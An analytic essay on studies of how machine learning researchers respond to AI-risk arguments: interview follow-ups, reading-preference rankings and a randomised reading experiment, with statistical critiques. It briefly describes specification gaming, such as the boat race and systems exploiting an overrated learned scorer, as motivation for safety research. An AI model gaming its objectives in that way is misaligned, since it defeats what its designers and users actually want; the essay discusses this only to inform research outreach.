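Half of the AI researchers who answered a follow-up from Gates in 2022 said their interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. When Field later gave researchers short texts about AI risk in a randomised experiment, their opinions barely changed. Conversation may persuade people better than reading, but the two studies measured things too different to show this.

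A third study asked researchers which introductions to AI safety they liked. Its results are easy to mistake for evidence about persuasion.

### Which texts researchers prefer

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight texts and talks to about 28 researchers, picked at random from those with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. Each person read all eight in the same order, with the authors' names visible. The suggested times add up to three and a half hours.

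Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one ranking.

| Place | Author and title | Stage of reading | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (introduction and three posts) | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | 6 | 45 minutes |
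| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 1 | 30 minutes, shared with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 7 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 | 30 minutes, shared with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | 5 | 30 minutes |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 4 | 30 minutes |
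| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | 3 | 30 minutes |

Differences between neighbouring places in the table could easily be due to chance. On liking, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter on the study calculated that chance would produce a gap at least that large 29 per cent of the time if the true averages were equal. That calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.5, the figure would fall to about 14 per cent, which is still far from convincing. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more believable, because Steinhardt led and Carlsmith came last or joint last on all three questions.

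Length does not explain the order. Steinhardt's posts had the same suggested time as each of the three items that came last, and the longest item came second.

Gates and Burns concluded that participants preferred texts that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues, especially technical ones with little philosophy. The written comments support this conclusion, since participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. The ranking supports it less clearly. Gates, who was not a machine learning researcher, came second with a talk about other people's opinions. Christiano came sixth, although he had worked on machine learning for years and his talk surveyed technical research. Even Steinhardt's winning posts discuss philosophy, comparing engineers, who start from the faults of current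 systems, with philosophers, who use thought experiments to reason about very advanced ones.

Reputation may also have mattered, because people can take a claim more seriously from a respected colleague than from a stranger. But Russell, who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, came only fifth. A few participants may have been polite about Gates's talk because Gates was also running the study.

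Differences in tone and subject fit the ranking best. Another commenter noted that some of the popular texts were less insistent about existential risk, and that Cotra and Carlsmith were probably the most direct about it. Gates's talk is a partial exception because it also covered arguments for serious danger, but it did so by reporting how about 100 researchers had responded to them, so sceptical listeners would have heard their own objections.

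All participants got the items in the same order, which makes all these explanations less certain. The three least popular items were the three that came right after the favourite, so Carlsmith may have been less popular because it followed Steinhardt. Giving each participant a different order would have removed the problem.

None of the three questions was about whether a text had changed anyone's mind. A text can score high on agreement because it contains little that its readers would dispute, and only a small part of Steinhardt's posts is about AI risk. The ranking could help someone choose a text that won't annoy a colleague, but it is much less useful for predicting what she will believe after reading it.

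### A randomised test of four readings

Field did measure beliefs before and after reading. His software randomly gave each participant one of four short passages:

- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the same essay on misspecified objectives that Gates and Burns had used
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about technology that concentrates on other inventions
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future
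- a WIRED news article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a baseline

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading the passage, which took under five minutes. Of the 111 survey participants, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage.

After reading, people agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The changes were not strong enough for Field to conclude that the reading had an effect. Aschenbrenner's dramatic story did not produce clearly different results from the WIRED article.

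With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Take the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on which answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points before the reading. Suppose that each person's answers before and after correlated at 0.8. The individual changes would then have a standard deviation of

1.19 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.75

With 22 people in each group, the smallest difference between a safety text and the baseline that the study had a four-in-five chance of detecting was about

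2.8 × 0.75 × √(2 / 22) ≈ 0.63 points

The 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that chance and a 5 per cent significance threshold. For the average to move by 0.63, nearly two-thirds of a text's readers would have to shift one step in the same direction on the five-point scale while the baseline group stayed where it was, and few five-minute readings have that large an effect. A text that moved one reader in five by one step would be worth knowing about, but detecting it reliably would take about 220 readers per text.

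Field interprets the small shifts as support for the idea that researchers hold robust, coherent worldviews that they find hard to revise. That may be true, but the study could detect only large changes, so it is weak evidence that people resist small ones. There was also limited room for movement on one statement, because 77 per cent of participants already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

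Another difficulty, which matters more for misspecified objectives, is that none of the nine statements is about how hard designers will find it to specify what they want. The statements cover subjects such as how far away AGI is, whether people can always switch off a badly behaved AI and whether safety work wastes time. A participant whom Russell had just convinced that objectives are hard to specify could not have recorded that change of mind.

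When Field asked participants whether they found the arguments in four passages plausible and convincing, Russell's essay was the best received. It had ranked fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study. The two studies used different samples and different comparison texts, which in Field's case included Joy's general warning and Aschenbrenner's forecast. How well an essay is received evidently depends a good deal on what else people have read.

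### What the interviewees said months later

Gates e-mailed 86 of the 97 interviewees five to six months after their conversations, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and twelve (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. Only four people did not reply, so even if they were uninterested, leaving them out cannot have distorted these figures much.

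A larger problem is that the answers are hard to interpret, because Gates asked yes-or-no questions and did not ask which belief had changed or in which direction. Among the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the other 35. Some of those in the second group who reported an effect may have accepted the argument later, others may have thought of better reasons to reject it, and a few perhaps just remembered an interesting conversation. Gates found some reassurance in the optional comments, which suggested that many people had something meaningful in mind.

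Gates also had no control group. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, so any researcher who followed the news that spring had reasons unrelated to the interviews to reconsider their views on AI. People are also not very good at knowing why they changed their minds. Asking people by e-mail whether the interview had an effect suggests that it did, and someone who enjoyed a paid conversation may be inclined to agree.

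Suppose that Gates had interviewed only 41 people, kept another 41 as a control group, and asked everyone six months later whether their views on AI risk had changed. If 51 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second said yes, the best estimate of the interview's effect would be 16 percentage points, less than a third of the headline figure. The 95 per cent interval would run from about −5 to 37 points, so the study would have needed more people as well as a control group.

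During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said they had changed their minds about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, which inflates that share. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), and Gates recommends the question as a quick test of whether a conversation has worked. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but each person gave both answers to the same interviewer, so an agreeable person might well say yes twice.

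Thirteen interviewees had said that they might be interested in long-term safety research, but none of them later reported doing anything new. All 12 people who did report new actions had either said no to such research or given no recorded answer about it. The numbers are tiny, so this could be chance. Eleven of the 13 interested people replied, and if 15 per cent of people generally take some action, a group of 11 would include nobody who had done so about one time in six. Still, the result is a reason not to count people as recruits just because they express interest.

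### Four approaches

People who want researchers to take specification risk more seriously have tried or proposed at least four approaches. These have different aims, so simply ranking them would be misleading.

**Arguments about future systems** aim to change researchers' judgement directly. They have the best evidence of winning at least provisional agreement, because 55 of the 97 interviewees called the alignment argument valid at some point. Researchers also complain that these arguments are speculative, and Field found no clear effect from reading them. Gates found that people who rejected the idea of AGI hardly ever reported changing their minds in the interview. Their views could still shift, though. Of the 30 interviewees who said at some point that AGI would never happen, 9 also estimated when it would. In the four cases that Gates checked, they had said "never" first.

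**Catalogues of specification gaming** record failures that have already happened, so they don't rely on forecasts. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of systems that satisfied their objectives in ways nobody wanted, of which the boat race is the most famous. Neither reading study included a catalogue, so they provide no direct evidence on whether one changes minds. Indirect support comes from readers of the eight texts, who asked for empirical evidence, and from some interviewees, who wanted examples from current systems before they would work on alignment.

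A catalogue of failures is good evidence that specification errors happen, but weaker evidence that they are dangerous. Someone noticed every failure on the list, so a reader can reasonably conclude that people usually notice. The catalogue also doesn't show how many objectives worked as intended. The failures of 2026 would make a more worrying list than one of simulated boats, but no one has tested whether they persuade sceptics.

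**Concrete research problems close to a person's own work** are meant to prompt researchers to act. Gates came to favour these because interviewees seemed to judge alignment work by how well it fitted what they were already doing. Some also took "alignment" to mean ethics. Most of those who showed interest wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Gates therefore recommends offering projects that people can add to their existing work without abandoning a research programme.

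This advice is sensible, but the only evidence for it is what people said they needed. Gates did not test it by offering a suitable problem to only some interviewees and seeing who started work. The follow-up is slight evidence against it, as Gates acknowledges, because the people who had expressed interest were not the ones who acted. They may never have found a suitable problem, which would support the advice, or their interest may only have been polite.

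**Making safety work interesting and prestigious** was the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks's plan for changing his whole field. In the Alignment Newsletter, he explains why he and his co-authors wrote a paper of open safety problems for ordinary machine learning researchers. He wanted more than a third of them to work on safety, and did not expect to persuade them with philosophy. "I'll try winning them over with interesting problems," he wrote, adding that he would try to have the work rewarded with prestige. The paper avoids the term "AGI", which he considered a non-starter for most academics, and leaves existential risk implicit or only hints at it.

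One of Hendrycks's examples shows how the plan could reach the fields where Gates found the most doubt. Computer vision researchers have long studied adversarial robustness, which is whether a classifier still works on pictures altered to fool it. Hendrycks argues that proxies need the same protection. If a trained model scores how well another system serves people, the second system is under pressure to find inputs that the scorer overrates, much as an attacker looks for pictures that the classifier gets wrong. A vision researcher can therefore help with misspecified objectives by doing work she already respects. She doesn't have to accept the alignment argument or learn reinforcement learning, which Hendrycks thinks much useful safety research doesn't need.

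His comments give reasons for the plan but no results. The plan is consistent with the complaints from the eight-text study, since participants disliked exactly what he left out, and with the broad support for more safety research in the AI Impacts surveys.

Gentler introductions may also lead people to work on topics less relevant to existential safety, as a commenter on the study by Gates and Burns feared. A researcher could spend years making classifiers robust to stickers on road signs without considering what happens when a capable system optimises a bad proxy. Hendrycks would reply that the field needs many incremental improvements, which a few committed specialists cannot supply, and that people who ignore present risks are unlikely to take on unfamiliar ones. That is a reasonable bet for someone who mainly wants the work done, but it is less useful to anyone who wants researchers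 to make up their own minds about the danger, because researchers cannot assess an argument that a paper only hints at.

### Are sceptics uninformed?

All four approaches can end up treating disagreement as a failure of communication. One reader raised this with Gates and Burns in a comment that begins *Do you plan on doing any research into the cruxes of disagreement*. The commenter wrote that many participants seemed to know the basic ideas about safety already and not to believe them, and that the study risked presupposing that the arguments were right and needed only better framing. The commenter also found it suspicious how little intellectual credit people in effective altruism gave to machine learning researchers outside their movement. This impression came from a very quick look at some 60 pages of answers, so it doesn't establish how many participants were informed sceptics.

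O'Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism. They write that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. Researchers might differ from the public, since a specialist who hears a technical argument for the first time may really be missing something. But it is still tempting to blame ignorance when researchers disagree, because it is more comfortable to think that critics haven't read your work than that they found it weak.

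Gates answered the comment by pointing to the interviews, in which about 100 researchers had been asked for their reasons. A separate reply attributed some of the disagreement to different goals. Even if the risk is high, a person who mostly cares about her own life and career may be rational to continue ordinary AI research. This better explains why people choose not to work on safety than why they call the argument invalid.

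A stronger reply is that some of the scepticism probably comes from not having heard the case for concern. In Field's survey, a third of participants knew at most the name of the alignment problem, and those who knew less about safety concepts tended to be less worried. The boat race and Russell's essay are not common knowledge in every part of the field, so it isn't condescending to tell researchers about them.

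But the same data show that researchers can know a central idea in AI safety without being persuaded that it applies to the systems they expect. Among participants who were familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent still agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the others. If "familiar" means the 21 per cent who knew the idea at least fairly well, the 29 per cent is only about seven people, and the whole gap could be due to chance.

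Some critics also raised objections that more reading about safety would not have resolved. One of Field's participants complained that the passage had extended a line on a graph without considering whether it might level off. By that logic, the participant wrote, transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. This is a substantive objection to a forecast of rapid progress, and better writing should not remove it. But it has no bearing on Russell's claim about objectives, which would be true of a capable machine whether it arrived in five years or fifty. A researcher who encounters the two claims together may reject Russell's because they doubt the forecast.
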